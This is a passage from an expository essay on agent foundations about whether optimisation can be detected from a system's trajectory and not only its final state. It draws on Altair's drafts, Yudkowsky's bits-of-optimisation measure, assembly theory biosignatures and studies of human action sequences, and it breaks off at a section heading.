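# Detecting optimisation from a system's trajectory rather than its final state

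## The question and the terms it needs

In agent foundations, the branch of theory that tries to define mathematically what an agent is, optimisation broadly means the movement of a system towards a small set of its possible states that rank high by some criterion. Examples include a computer closing in on the minimum of a function, a crew building a house and a species adapting to its surroundings. An outside observer often has only the system's behaviour to go on. The question is whether someone who watches a system change over time can tell that something in it is optimising, and how much this adds to looking only at the final state. This is difficult because ordinary physical processes also bring many different starting states to the same final state.

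Alex Altair's draft *Introduction to optimization* (2023) sets two cases on Dynasys, an imaginary barren planet, because Earth is so full of optimisation that one instance is hard to isolate. In the first case, space probes land all over the planet, then roll far from their landing places and gather in clusters. Fog hides the huge craters that cover the ground, and the probes have rolled down the crater walls. In the second case, a robotic mission collects samples and loads them into a rocket, whose program flies it back to Earth.

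Both cases end in a small set of states. The probes could have come to rest anywhere on the planet, and the samples could have stayed on Dynasys or drifted off into space. But only the rocket contains a steering device, with sensors, a computer and controls that act on its flight. Altair also notes that a probe would reach the bottom of the crater almost regardless of what was inside it, whereas a rocket needs very particular insides even to leave the ground.

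### States, trajectories and basins

A state is a complete description of a system at one moment. A probe's state includes its velocity as well as its position, since a probe at rest on the crater wall and a probe passing the same spot on its way uphill have different futures. The rocket's state is a much longer description, which includes the fuel, the launch site, the pull of nearby bodies and the contents of the computer's memory. A trajectory is the sequence of states that a system passes through over time, so a change in the rocket's memory while it stands on the pad is part of its trajectory. The final state is the state at the end of the observed period, taken without the states before it. The observer chooses when that period ends, so someone who stops watching ten minutes after launch has a final state in which the samples are nowhere near Earth.

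Altair treats both cases as dynamical systems, meaning a set of states together with a rule that carries each state to the next. The Santa Fe Institute's glossary entry *dynamical system* includes the same two parts and allows rules that involve chance. If the rule is deterministic, every state has exactly one future, and an observer with the rocket's complete state on the launch pad, the laws of physics and unlimited computing power could predict the flight without watching it. Real observers lack all three. *My research agenda in agent foundations* (Altair, 2023) lists as an open problem whether anyone could effectively tell from a single state that optimisation lies ahead.

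Inferring a system's history from its final state is harder still. *Algorithmic thermodynamics and three types of optimization* (Daniel C, 2025) uses the example of Maxwell's demon, an imaginary gatekeeper who opens and shuts a door between two halves of a box of gas until all the particles are on the right. A particle on the right may have started there, or the demon may have let it through, and the gas looks the same either way. If the underlying physics is reversible, information about which happened must be preserved somewhere. Here it is in the demon's memory, so an observer who sees only the gas can't recover it. A probe at the bottom of a crater poses the same problem because it may have rolled or landed there, and a record of its trajectory would show which.

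An attractor is a set of states that nearby trajectories approach and then stay close to. In the crater, it consists of the states in which the probe lies still at the bottom. The basin of attraction is the set of all starting states whose trajectories end at a given attractor. In the crater, this includes every landing place inside the rim, so long as the probe does not arrive fast enough to bounce out. For the rocket, the states with the samples on Earth serve as the attractor, and the basin is the set of states from which the flight succeeds, which might allow for some variation in wind, launch angle and thrust.

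The two basins differ in which disturbances the system can recover from. Flint (2020), in *The ground of optimization*, compares a ball in a valley with the same ball and valley plus a robot whose goal is to get the ball to the bottom. Hardly any microscopic change will stop a ball from rolling down, while flipping a single bit of critical code can disable the robot. The rocket is probably like the robot in that it can tolerate a gust but not a corrupted memory cell. Still, the existence of an attractor does not by itself distinguish the two cases on Dynasys. Daniel C describes the typical picture of optimisation as an agent that gives its environment a convergent attractor, but a crater provides one without an agent.

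### Better than what, and less likely than what

To call a change an improvement, an observer needs a state ordering, which is a ranking of all states from worse to better by some criterion, with ties allowed. In the crater, lower is better. The rocket's ordering is much more selective, with states where the samples are safely on Earth at the top and nearly all others tied for last.

The ranking takes no account of what a state will lead to. By the criterion "the samples are safely on Earth", an intact rocket waiting on Dynasys ranks no higher than one that has just blown up. So the rocket's trajectory can run level for the whole flight and rise only at the end, even though the steering took place earlier. Nor does the ranking have to be anyone's preference. Dovetail's *Order-theoretic optimization* makes this point with a ball rolling downhill, which moves up the ordering although there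 may be nobody for whom lower is better. (Dovetail is a research group in agent foundations, and Altair, in *About this wiki*, takes responsibility for writing its pages.)

The observer must choose the ordering before seeing the result. Otherwise, they could put that result at the top, and any trajectory would look like a successful approach to its target. Dovetail's *Defining optimization* lists this problem among the cases that a good definition has to clear up, but does not treat it as a serious threat.

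The observer also needs a default distribution, which gives the probability of each state if no optimiser is present. This distribution determines which outcomes would be surprising. An observer who doesn't know about the craters would use orbital mechanics to predict where each probe will land, and would naturally expect it to stay near there, so the clusters would be startling. With a map of the terrain, the same observer would expect the probes to roll downhill and would not be surprised by the clusters, even though the probes' behaviour is the same.

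Altair considers several defaults for the rocket. Someone who knows nothing might spread probability evenly over the region of space containing both planets. Someone who knows how much energy the fuel will release could give equal weight to every outcome that releases that much. A still better informed observer might consider only the orbits of the right energy that pass through the launch point. The more the observer assumes, the less surprising a safe return becomes, and Altair accepts that there is not always a clear, objective choice of default. This is awkward in the crater example, because the clusters call for explanation under only one of the two defaults, the one drawn up in the fog or the one drawn up from the map, even though neither includes an optimiser.

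### Three claims that run together

With these terms in place, "it is optimising" comes apart into three claims.

An optimising system is a whole system whose state tends to move up some ordering of states, whatever the cause. The planet, its gravity and the probes together form one, as do the rocket and its surroundings. Flint uses the term similarly, for a system that tends to move from a broad basin of states towards a small target set despite perturbations, and explicitly counts the ball in a valley as an example.

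Saying that the system contains an optimiser, a part responsible for the movement up the ordering, is a further claim. Dovetail's *Optimizer* warns against assuming that such a part exists just because the whole system is optimising, and offers a way to look for one. If two states differ only in one region, and only one of them leads to an optimising trajectory, that is good evidence that the optimisation belongs to that region. Replacing the rocket's guidance computer with a block of equal weight would presumably stop the samples from arriving, whereas a probe whose electronics were replaced in the same way would still roll down as before.

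The comparison needs care, though, because a search for whatever makes a difference would pick out the terrain. If the crater were filled in, the probes would stay where they land. Altair's draft *The optimization toolbox* (2023) discusses a related problem in Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules. Altering a few blank cells might create a moving pattern that destroys an optimiser elsewhere on the grid. Altair would not call those blank cells part of the optimiser, even though its success depended on their being blank. Altair's draft *Detecting optimization* (2023) gives a stricter description, in which an optimiser in the full sense is a localised region from which the optimisation is causally controlled. That would rule out much that is only necessary for the optimisation, provided control can be defined.

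Some optimising systems seem to have no such region. Flint's example is a tree, which grows towards its full size and can grow a new trunk after being cut down at the base. The tree doesn't divide into a part that optimises and a part that is optimised. Altair says much the same of biological evolution. If all the life on any one square mile of the Earth were destroyed, the rest of the biosphere would fill it in again.

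An agent is an optimiser that selects actions for their expected consequences, which not every optimiser does. The rocket's computer might follow a fixed timetable of engine burns and correct its course whenever the sensors report a deviation. Or it might predict where each of several burns would lead and choose one on that basis. Either design could fly the samples home along the same path, but only the computer that predicts is an agent. A review published beneath Flint's essay argues for a stricter definition of agency as optimisation plus learning, meaning that an agent can steer a whole class of possible worlds towards an outcome without knowing beforehand which of them it is in. Under this definition, a rocket that carried a table of exact planetary positions and could not correct the table would not be an agent.

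Dovetail describes agents as a type of optimiser, assuming they are successful. This condition matters for detection because a trajectory without improvement does not show that a system lacks the machinery for improvement. For example, a rocket with excellent guidance but a cracked fuel line never moves up the ordering.

### Whether the crater counts

There is no accepted formal definition of an optimising system, and authors differ on whether the crater should count as one. Altair and Dovetail think it should. Dovetail concedes that very simple systems with attractors are hardly model cases of optimisation, since people care about optimisation for being unusual or impressive, but still counts them and regards agents as the more interesting cases. When a reader objected that a solar flare would probably qualify too, Altair agreed that it might, but argued that the broad class should be understood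 before the narrower and more dangerous one.

Other definitions require a search, which excludes the crater. Eliezer Yudkowsky's entry *Optimization* (2026) describes a process that reaches otherwise improbable states by searching for actions and plans predicted to lead to them. *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019) requires an internal search guided by an explicitly represented objective.

The best-known argument against defining optimisation by outcomes is Filan's *Bottle caps aren't optimisers*. A lid keeps water in a bottle far more reliably than no lid would, but it is just a rigid object. Filan's liver is a harder example, because it is complicated and his bank balance would suffer badly without it, but it seems wrong to say that the liver is optimising his bank balance. He concludes that a definition should refer to the algorithm inside the system, ideally so that someone could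 check for optimisation without running it. In a later review of the post, he wrote that, to his knowledge, nobody had developed such a definition. Flint argues instead that the person and the surrounding economy together form an optimising system, and that asking whether the liver is the part doing the optimising is like asking whether the planet or the star is doing the orbiting.

There is also a practical objection to the broad usage. The review of Flint's essay points out that a category of "optimisation risks" that ignored learning would group pandemics and runaway global warming with AI, although their remedies have little in common. This seems right as a warning about how to use the category, but it is a weaker reason to deny that the probes and the rocket share something worth naming.

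The choice changes what a detector has to do. If the crater counts as optimisation, a detector that responds to the gathering probes is correct, and it only has to show that the probes converge. If only steering counts, the same response is a false alarm, and the detector also has to rule out the terrain, which takes evidence about causes beyond the clusters themselves. Two people could therefore agree on every fact about Dynasys and still disagree about whether the detector works. Keeping the three claims apart removes most of that disagreement, because the crater can then be an optimising system without containing a steering device or an agent.

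A definition would not be enough, because we would also need a workable way to apply it, which Dovetail treats as a separate problem. In 2026 a forum user asked, in *What Separates an Optimizer From Something We Merely Describe as Optimizing?*, whether there was any accepted threshold between an optimiser and something merely described as one. The reply was that this is still an open research question, but that, as a rule of thumb, a thing is more like an optimiser the more successfully it reaches a target from any starting conditions and past any obstacles. Applying that rule requires more than one observation.

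### What an observer may have

Evidence comes in different amounts, and some of it requires interference. A disturbance is an outside push that changes the state but not the rules by which the system works, such as a gust that blows the rocket off course. A mechanism intervention changes the rules themselves, for instance by rewiring the rocket so that the command for a left turn produces a right turn. From least to most, an observer may have:

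- a final state, which can be so improbable under the default distribution that it calls for an explanation;
- one trajectory, which preserves the route and the order of events that the final state may have lost;
- many trajectories from different starting states, which show how large the basin is and whether the ending depends on the beginning;
- trajectories after a disturbance, which show whether the system still reaches the same end, and which kinds of push it can absorb;
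- trajectories after a mechanism intervention, which can show whether behaviour adjusts when the old actions no longer have their old effects;
- a view of the inside, which may reveal sensors, controls that depend on them, and a stored criterion.

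## What the final state alone can show

An observer who has only the final state can still measure how surprising it is, using a method Yudkowsky proposed in September 2008 in a blog post also titled *Optimization*. The observer counts the states that rank at least as high as the one that occurred, then divides by the number of all possible states. A smaller fraction means that the system has hit a smaller target. Because these fractions are often minute, Yudkowsky takes the base-2 logarithm of the reciprocal, which gives an answer in bits. A one-in-a-million target is about 20 bits, and each further bit halves the target.

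His example is a Toyota Corolla, which contains roughly 10<sup>29</sup> atoms. Hardly any arrangement of those atoms is a vehicle, and most of those vehicles would serve a driver worse than the Corolla does. Some would serve better, so the Corolla is not optimal, but it still scores an enormous number of bits because the better arrangements are such a small fraction of all possible arrangements.

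Counting states in this way treats them all as equally likely. A follow-up post from October 2008, *Measuring Optimization Power*, also allows for unequal probabilities and describes the result as the surprise of someone who believes that no optimisation process is around. Altair builds the default distribution into the formula and calls the result "absolute optimisation". For a state x, it is

−log₂ P(a state ranked at least as high as x),

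where P is the probability under the default distribution. Altair's draft *Introduction to optimization* illustrates this with three fair coins, ordered by the number of heads. There are eight equally likely sequences in four ranks.

| Result | Sequences at least as good | Default probability | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three heads | 1 of 8 | 0.125 | 3 |
| Two heads | 4 of 8 | 0.5 | 1 |
| One head | 7 of 8 | 0.875 | 0.19 |
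| No heads | 8 of 8 | 1 | 0 |

A sequence with two heads scores only one bit because three sequences tie at that rank. If the observer ranked all eight sequences without ties, the second best would score two bits.

A state can score a few bits by chance. Altair points out that a state in the middle of the ranking already has one bit. More generally, the chance of scoring at least k bits with no optimiser present is at most 1 in 2<sup>k</sup>. Three fair coins will score 3 bits one time in eight, so that score is weak evidence of optimisation, while a score of 30 bits would occur by chance at most once in about a billion tries.

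Even a high score does not measure how probable it is that an optimiser is present. A commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* compared the measure to a p-value, which is the probability that chance alone would produce a result at least as extreme as the one observed. To judge whether an optimiser is present, an observer has to compare how probable the actual outcome is with one and without one. Suppose any optimiser would be sure to reach at least 100 bits. A 10-bit outcome would then count against there being one, even though chance produces an outcome at least that good only once in 1,024 tries.

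The score also doesn't measure how much better the outcome is, or how hard it was to find by any method other than guessing. A 2012 forum thread, *How to measure optimisation power*, illustrates the first omission with a solution that is ten thousand bits harder to hit but only slightly better. A commenter there illustrates the second with two puzzles. In one, the solver must find a number that gives a required total when added to a given number. In the other, the solver must find true-or-false values that give a logical formula a required value. The puzzles can be set up so that a random guess has the same chance of solving each. A correct answer to either then earns the same number of bits, even though subtraction solves the first and nobody knows a fast method that works on every case of the second.

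### A target chosen afterwards

All of this takes the state ordering as given. Someone who sees only a final state usually doesn't know which ordering the system was moving up, if any. Suppose that 20 coins land in an irregular sequence. An ordering that puts this sequence at the top and ties all the others below it gives a score of 20 bits, the same as for 20 heads. In a continuous system, where any single state can have probability zero, the same kind of ordering gives an infinite score. The economist Robin Hanson raised the problem in a comment on Yudkowsky's first post, writing that without a narrow enough prior on what a system might prefer, we could explain any behaviour as the optimisation of something.

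Altair's draft *Detecting optimization* takes its answer from probability theory. With a fair coin, 20 heads in a row have the same probability as any other sequence of 20 flips, 1 in 1,048,576. They look suspicious because the hypothesis that the coin always lands heads explains them far better. Suppose the observer initially gives that hypothesis a probability of 1 in 1,000 and the fair coin the rest, so the odds are 999 to 1 in favour of the fair coin. An always-heads coin is certain to produce 20 heads, so seeing them shifts the odds by a factor of 1,048,576, to about 1,050 to 1 against the fair coin.

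The observer could also imagine a coin built to produce one particular irregular sequence, which would make that sequence just as certain. There are 1,048,576 possible sequences, and one such coin for each. If the observer spread a prior of 1 in 1,000 evenly over these coins, each would start with a probability of about one in a billion. Seeing a sequence would raise the probability of the matching coin by a factor of about a million, back to about 1 in 1,000, so the observer would have no more reason than before to think that the coin is rigged.

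Yudkowsky reaches a similar conclusion by considering message length. Telling someone what a mind wants is worthwhile only if it shortens the total message needed to describe what happens. If the supposed goal is one irregular sequence of 30 flips, stating it takes as long as listing the flips, so the message is no shorter. He replied to Hanson that a belief about a system's preferences is worth having if it makes some outcomes less surprising than others in advance.

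An observer may not need to know the final goal to recognise optimisation. Yudkowsky imagines finding alien machinery in space with cables made of a flexible superconductor that works at high temperatures and carries heavy currents. An engineer could recognise that these cables are extremely good at moving electricity without knowing what the electricity was for. The ordering here ranks cables by how well they carry current, which the engineer had reason to care about before seeing these ones.

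However, when a final state is very improbable, the Bayesian argument only rejects the default, and the observer still has to find out which other explanation is right. A coin that always lands heads is not an optimiser, and as Yudkowsky remarks, we can just say that it lands heads without saying that it wants to. He responds similarly to the creationist argument that atoms shaken in a box would almost never form a rabbit. This shows that rabbits don't come from random shuffling, but not whether a designer or natural selection made them.

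### States with short descriptions

The coin argument relies on someone thinking of the always-heads coin. Altair wants a rule that would find such alternatives instead, and he proposes description length. The hypotheses are all the programs that could generate the state, and the prior gives more weight to shorter programs. A state with a short description therefore always has a reasonably probable alternative to chance. A million heads in a row are suspicious because a very short program prints them, whereas a typical irregular sequence of a million flips needs a program about as long as itself. The rule also covers patterns that few people would notice, such as flips that match the binary digits of pi, which a short program can also generate.

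Altair also gives a reason to expect optimisers to pursue orderings with short descriptions. An optimiser is only part of the system, so if it stores its ordering inside itself, the ordering has to be much smaller than a description of the whole system. This argument does not cover every case, since evolution, as Altair notes, has no target written down anywhere.

When a program can compute the ordering of outcomes, the bits of optimisation an outcome scores put an upper limit on its description length. If a sequence of N fair coin flips scores k bits, at most 2<sup>N−k</sup> sequences rank at least as high. A program can list the sequences from the top down, with a fixed rule for ties, and identify the outcome by its place in the list, which takes at most about N − k bits. The outcome's description length is therefore at most roughly N − k bits plus the length of the program that computes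 the ordering. For example, 700 heads in 1,000 flips score about 123 bits. The sequence may look irregular, but it has a description about 123 bits shorter than the full list of flips, before adding the program that counts heads. An ordering invented afterwards to favour one irregular sequence doesn't shorten the description, because the program for that ordering has to contain the sequence.

There are two difficulties in using this as a test. First, description length is uncomputable, meaning that no program can calculate it for every state. If such a program existed, a slightly longer one could search for the first sequence whose description length is over a billion bits and print it. But this second program would itself be a far shorter description of that sequence, which is a contradiction. An observer can instead run a compression program, which gives an upper limit on description length.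 This can show that a state is simple, but a failure to compress the state doesn't show that it has no pattern. An ordinary file compressor would fail to shrink the binary digits of pi, for example, even though a short program can generate them. Second, description length depends somewhat on the choice of programming language, which hardly matters for a million coins but could matter a great deal for twenty.

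The other difficulty is that ordinary physics produces simple states. Mineralogists measure, also in bits, how much information it takes to specify the arrangement of atoms in a crystal's repeating unit. *Molecular assembly indices of mineral heteropolyanions* (Hazen, Burns and colleagues, 2024) reports a score of zero for diamond and 47 other native-element minerals. This measure is not the same as description length, but a perfect diamond also has a short description, since one pattern and the size of the stone are enough. Altair uses a similar example, an ice cube, which has a shorter description than the same amount of liquid water. He thinks that a system is objectively being optimised when its description length falls, though he says he is still working through the mathematics. Anyone who already counts the crater as an optimising system can also count a freezing pond as one, but the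 pond is a false positive if the purpose is to find an optimiser.

### Does it matter how the state was reached?

The ice cube comes from a long argument in the comments under *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, a forum post from May 2023 that reviews several ways to quantify optimisation. One participant described a robot that tidies a room. Suppose the probability of finding the room tidy without the robot is 1 in 2,048. If the robot tidies it, the outcome counts as 11 bits of optimisation. If someone else would have tidied the room half the time anyway, the same outcome counts as only one bit. The robot and the final state are the same in both cases, and only the probability of a tidy room without the robot has changed.

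Garrett Baker objected that this makes optimisation depend on what the observer knows. Someone who fully understood the robot would not be surprised by a tidy room, so on this view a person who knew everything would never find an optimiser. Altair replied that Baker had misunderstood the measure, which is how surprising the state would be to someone who believed no optimiser was present. An observer who knows about the robot can still calculate this, even though the tidy room no longer surprises them. This answers Baker's original objection, but the observer still has to decide what the world would be like without the robot.

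Another commenter complained that the measure depends on which state occurred but not on how the system got there. If one button brings about the best world you can think of and another beside it gives you a taco, pressing either takes the same effort, but the first scores vastly more bits. Picking up a bottle of water from a table is easy and making one out of a uniform soup of matter is very hard, though both end with a bottle in your hand. The commenter considered repairing the measure with a default that depends on the surroundings, so that getting a taco scores more in a desert than in Berkeley, but thought that working out this default was "the entire problem, basically".

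Altair replied that the measure is distinct from the definition, just as an object's length is distinct from what makes it an object. He applies "optimisation" to whole systems, so the measure does not have to divide credit between an agent and its surroundings. For the default, he suggested description length, which he considers a fact about the ice cube rather than about anyone's beliefs.

The complaint about the route seems correct, but a better formula for scoring the final state could not fix it, because any score based only on that state must be the same for two histories that end in it. Using description length gives the observer less freedom to choose a default, but it ignores what would have happened without an optimiser, so water that freezes by itself gets credit. Another participant suggested a more direct remedy, setting up the same messy room twice and putting the robot in only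 one of them. This requires a second room as well as the final state of the first.

### Trying to count how much better

*Towards Measures of Optimisation* mainly tried to improve on Yudkowsky's measure by including the size of an improvement. An ordering records only which outcomes are better than others, while a utility function gives each outcome a number and so can also record that the second best of three is nearly as good as the best. These numbers have no natural zero or unit. Multiplying them all by ten or adding five to each leaves the preferences the same, so it should not change a sensible measure of optimisation either. One measure the post tried sets the worst outcome's utility to zero, then takes the share of the default expected utility that comes from outcomes at least as good as the one achieved. But this score depends on the worst outcome, even if that outcome has no chance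 of happening. The worse that outcome is, the closer the score comes to Yudkowsky's, which ignores the size of an improvement.

In August 2023 a sequel turned the search into a mathematical problem. It compares the default distribution with the distribution of outcomes that an action brings about, and lists six formal conditions for a measure:

- small changes in the probabilities or utilities never make it jump;
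- multiplying all utilities by the same positive number does not change it;
- adding the same number to all utilities does not change it;
- it is zero when expected utility stays the same;
- it is higher for an action with higher expected utility;
- its value for a mixture of two distributions is the weighted average of its values for each.

A seventh, informal condition is that the measure should be interesting and not weird. The sequel proves that a measure meets the six formal conditions only if it is the expected utility itself, with zero set at the default and some choice of unit. That is not interesting, because it adds nothing to the utility function that went in. Since "interesting" has no exact definition, the result is not a strict impossibility theorem, and the sequel calls it moderately strong evidence that no measure meets all seven conditions.

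Yudkowsky's measure fails three of the six criteria. For example, if three equally likely outcomes have utilities 0, 3 and 4, an action that always brings about the middle outcome has an expected utility of 3 and scores 0.58 bits. An action that gives the worst and best outcomes with equal probability has an expected utility of only 2 but scores 0.79 bits on average. The worse action scores higher because the measure gives more bits to rarer successes, regardless of how much they are worth.

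The sequel also describes a proposal by Scott Garrabrant that drops the averaging condition and measures optimisation by the smallest change to the default distribution that would give an expected utility at least as high. This meets the other five formal conditions, but the score for an action is no longer the average of the scores for its possible outcomes. That is a loss for someone who sees only the final state, which is one outcome rather than the whole distribution. Altair would not accept that utilities are needed. He thinks they matter to agents, who must choose between gambles, but that optimisation needs only an ordering. If he is right, the result doesn't undermine his measure, though his measure still doesn't reflect how much better an outcome is.

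### Complicated molecules in many copies

Leroy Cronin, Sara Walker and colleagues developed assembly theory to infer selection from finished objects. Its main application is the search for extraterrestrial life, where a spacecraft may be able to analyse a sample but has no record of how its molecules formed. The baseline is chemistry without life, and the task is to identify molecules that it would almost never produce.

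The theory's central quantity is the assembly index. *Open, Reproducible Calculation of Assembly Indices* (2025) defines it as the smallest number of steps needed to construct an object from basic parts, when anything made along the way can be reused. With letters as the basic parts, HTHTHTHT takes three steps: H and T make HT, two copies of HT make HTHT, and two copies of HTHT make the full sequence. ABCDEFGH takes seven because it has no repeated parts. For molecules, the basic parts are chemical bonds, and two pieces join by sharing an atom. The shortest route is hard to compute, so *Identifying molecules as biosignatures with assembly theory and mass spectrometry* (Marshall, Mathis and colleagues, 2021) uses an algorithm that looks for duplicated fragments and gives an upper limit on the index.

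A high assembly index is not enough to show selection, since any large jumble of atoms has one. The theory also requires many identical copies. Marshall and colleagues illustrate this with Taxol, a complicated natural product. More than 10<sup>23</sup> different molecules share its chemical formula, so finding over 10,000 copies of this one would be very surprising without selection. In *Molecular assembly as a universal biosignature measurable by mass spectrometry*, Rutter, Sharma and colleagues (2026) combine the two requirements in a formula. Each kind of object with more than one copy contributes its share of all the objects in the sample multiplied by e<sup>a</sup>, where a is its assembly index. Each additional assembly step therefore multiplies the contribution by about 2.7. The total measures how much selection the sample needed.

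The number of copies brings this idea closer to Altair's proposal, which it may seem to oppose because the suspicious molecules are the ones that are hard to build. Ten thousand copies of one complicated molecule have a far shorter description than ten thousand different molecules of the same size, because one description covers every copy. A diamond also repeats itself, but its repeating unit is very simple. Requiring a complicated unit as well as repetition therefore avoids the false alarm from the simplest crystals.

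Marshall and colleagues simulated three million branching trees of possible joining steps to estimate what chance could produce, and found the most probable route to molecules of each index. At an index between 15 and 20, the chance of following that route was about 1 in 10<sup>23</sup>, or one molecule in a mole, which is too few for any known instrument to detect. They assumed an unlimited supply of ingredients and no particular chemistry.

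They then needed to estimate the index of unknown molecules. A tandem mass spectrometer selects a molecule by mass, breaks it up and records the masses of the fragments as peaks. The team expected molecules with a higher index to produce more peaks, and the two had a correlation of 0.89 in a test on more than 100 known molecules. They then analysed mixtures that included yeast, *E. coli*, beer, whisky, granite, coal, products of laboratory experiments on the origin of life, and several samples whose identity they did not know at the time, including a piece of the Murchison meteorite. Only samples from living things gave an index above about 15.

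A molecule must be present in many copies for the spectrometer to detect it, as *Metrology of Complexity* (2026) explains, so any detected molecule already meets the second requirement. *Assembly Spaces* (2026) puts the number at more than 10,000. The test can miss life, because living things also make simple molecules, and bay sediment and some of the whisky fell below the threshold. A high score was supposed to be much safer evidence, but the threshold's reliability depends on how well the samples represent lifeless chemistry. Marshall and colleagues took the figure of 15 from the same samples that it separates, although the simulation pointed to roughly the same range.

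Hazen and colleagues argue that they do not represent it well enough. They calculated the index for clusters of atoms inside minerals, choosing clusters that probably form as separate units in solution or in a melt before the crystal grows. Using the same kind of algorithm as Marshall and colleagues, they found an index of 20 for the cluster in ewingite, a uranium mineral, and 21 for the one in ilmajokite. A more exact method gives 18 for both. That method also lowers the indices of organic molecules, so Hazen and colleagues suggest that the matching threshold would be 13 or 14, which both clusters still exceed.

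Ewingite forms in oxidised surroundings, and Earth's oxygen comes from photosynthesis, so one could argue that life contributes to it indirectly. Hazen and colleagues answer that a lifeless planet could become oxidised too, and that ilmajokite forms without any biological influence. A better objection might be that they calculated the indices from crystal structures and did not detect the clusters in a mass spectrometer. This preserves the 2021 measurements, but not the general claim that only life makes molecules with an index of 15 or more in quantity. According to Hazen and colleagues, assembly theorists could either exclude inorganic molecules, which would weaken the claim that the test works for any chemistry, or move the threshold to a fuzzier range above 15.

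A different objection comes from data compression. In the example with letters, the sequence with repeated parts took fewer steps, and file compressors also look for repeated parts. Uthamacumaran, Abrahão and colleagues (2022) argue in *On the Salient Limitations of the Methods of Assembly Theory* that the assembly method is an encoding scheme that popular compression algorithms already use. They conclude that the index offers no substantial improvement over existing measures, and that others had already separated living from non-living compounds in this way. If they are right, assembly theory loses much of its claim to novelty, but the separation would still hold, with some added support from the other methods that also find it.

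Rutter and colleagues, from Cronin's group, still put the threshold at about 15 and defend the index against two older scores of molecular complexity. They argue that the index reflects the steps needed to build a molecule, and that an instrument can estimate it without the molecule's structure being known. This is useful for a spacecraft that may encounter unfamiliar molecules. It also partly answers the charge that the index adds nothing, although the two older scores are not compression algorithms, and it doesn't resolve the problem with the minerals.

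The minerals raise the problem of the default distribution again. A threshold of 15 depends on an assumption about what chemistry does without life, and Hazen and colleagues found chemistry that the assumption had left out. *Proto-Biosignatures and Planetary Geochemical Metabolism* (2026) similarly argues that a complex molecule shows little unless we know the geological conditions in which it formed and how the laboratory procedure may have changed it. This is hard to find out for a planet that nobody has visited.

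Even a reliable threshold would not show where the selection took place or whether it is still going on. Marshall and colleagues identified one sample as biological even though it was about 14 million years old and the organisms that made its molecules were long dead.

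## What one undisturbed trajectory adds

A complete recorded trajectory shows where the system started, which route it took and how long it needed. The starting point is enough to tell whether a probe at the bottom of a crater rolled there or landed there. The final state gets the same score in bits either way, but only a probe that rolled has moved up the ordering.

### Bits gained along the way

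To measure this movement, Altair's draft *Introduction to optimization* takes the score of the later state and subtracts the score of the earlier one. He calls the difference "relative optimisation", and it equals

log₂ [P(a state ranked at least as high as the start) ÷ P(a state ranked at least as high as the end)].

If the three coins go from one head (0.19 bits) to three heads (3 bits), the gain is about 2.8 bits. Moving down the ordering gives a negative score. A probe that landed at the bottom of the crater and stayed there scores zero. Altair compares the score of a single state to a voltage, which has meaning only as a difference between two points, and expects to care mostly about relative optimisation.

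The subtraction makes sense only if the observer scores both states against the same default distribution. For example, suppose a block of ice stays frozen from January to July. Under a default that follows the seasons, ice is ordinary in January and very surprising in July, so the block would gain many bits without changing.

Relative optimisation uses the start and the end but ignores the route. If a system gains five bits, loses two and gains four, its total is seven, the same as if it had gained seven directly. To include the route, Altair's draft *The optimization toolbox* plots the score against time. Altair proposes the name "optimisation power" for the bits gained per unit of time, by analogy with physical power, which is energy per unit of time.

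He sketches three curves that all end with a large gain. On the first, the score grows at an increasing rate throughout, a pattern he thinks is extremely common. On the second, the score gets worse for a while, then recovers and overtakes the first. On the third, it stays low until almost the end and then rises sharply.

Altair suggests that the second curve could indicate an agent. A system that only ever moves to a better neighbouring state can't take a route that begins with a loss, but an agent can, because it may expect the loss to lead to a larger gain. For example, a company that spends its savings on a factory is poorer for a year and may be much richer afterwards.

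However, momentum can also cause a dip. Suppose a probe lands at high speed, rolls up over a ridge and comes to rest in a deeper crater on the other side. If the observer ranks states by height, with lower counting as better, the probe gets worse before it gets better without any planning. If the observer ranks states by total mechanical energy instead, with less counting as better, the dip disappears because friction drains energy the whole way. So a dip is better evidence of planning when the observer has a reason to use that particular ordering and can rule out anything like momentum. Even then, the planning need not be in the system that dips. A squirrel that spends energy burying nuts in autumn may be following a habit that natural selection gave it.

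The late jump is harder to interpret. Altair describes a person who reads a manual, drives to a shop and collects an oddly shaped piece of metal to repair a tractor. Much later, a huge quantity of corn grows nearby as a result. If the ordering ranks states by the amount of corn, the trajectory is almost level until the harvest. An agent might produce the same curve by spending a long time learning and gathering resources before using them all at once. But a dam that cracks slowly for years and then bursts also produces a late jump if the ordering ranks states by the amount of water in the valley.

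### Steady approach and detours

Steady approach to a state is neither sufficient nor necessary for pursuing it as a goal. A cup of tea cools steadily towards room temperature without pursuing it, and someone who goes back upstairs for their keys moves away from the office while still trying to get there.

Jun, Nguyen-Truong and colleagues (2026), in *How You Move Tells What You'll Do*, report how often human activity steadily approaches its end by one measure of distance. They used video from head-mounted cameras, divided into short actions such as cutting a carrot. A video model called V-JEPA 2.1 turned the clip of each action into a list of numbers, and the distance between two clips was the difference between their lists. The team took 2,000 sequences of each length from three to eight actions and checked whether the distance to the last clip fell at every step.

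The first row below gives their results. The second gives the share that would pass if the actions between the first and last came in random order. (The 100% for three actions suggests that the team compared only these middle actions, since a single one can't be out of order.)

| Actions in the sequence | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady approach observed | 100% | 51% | 19% | 6% | 1.4% | 0.1% |
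| Expected from random order | 100% | 50% | 17% | 4.2% | 0.8% | 0.1% |

Real sequences of activity scored barely better than shuffled ones. Jun and colleagues conclude that people routinely move away from a goal before returning to it, but much of the result probably comes from the measure. Two clips from the same recording were on average 0.17 to 0.21 apart, while two clips of the same action from different recordings were 0.26 apart. So the distance mostly reflected the scene rather than the action. The "goal" was also defined as the last action in a stretch of consecutive actions, which need not be what the person was working towards. The figures are still a useful warning, because an observer who tested for pursuit with this distance would miss nearly all the longer sequences, even though people were acting purposefully in them.

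The same experiments show that a trajectory can contain information about someone's actions that its two endpoints lack. One version of the team's own model received only the first and last clips and had to identify each action in between from a list of 8,472. Another version also received the path that the wearer's head took. This extra information raised the share of correct answers from 29% to 33% for sequences of three actions, and from 15% to 34% for sequences of eight. The larger gain for longer sequences is what one would expect if endpoints that are further apart leave more possibilities open. However, identifying what someone did is easier than finding out whether they were optimising.

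### How long a blind search would take

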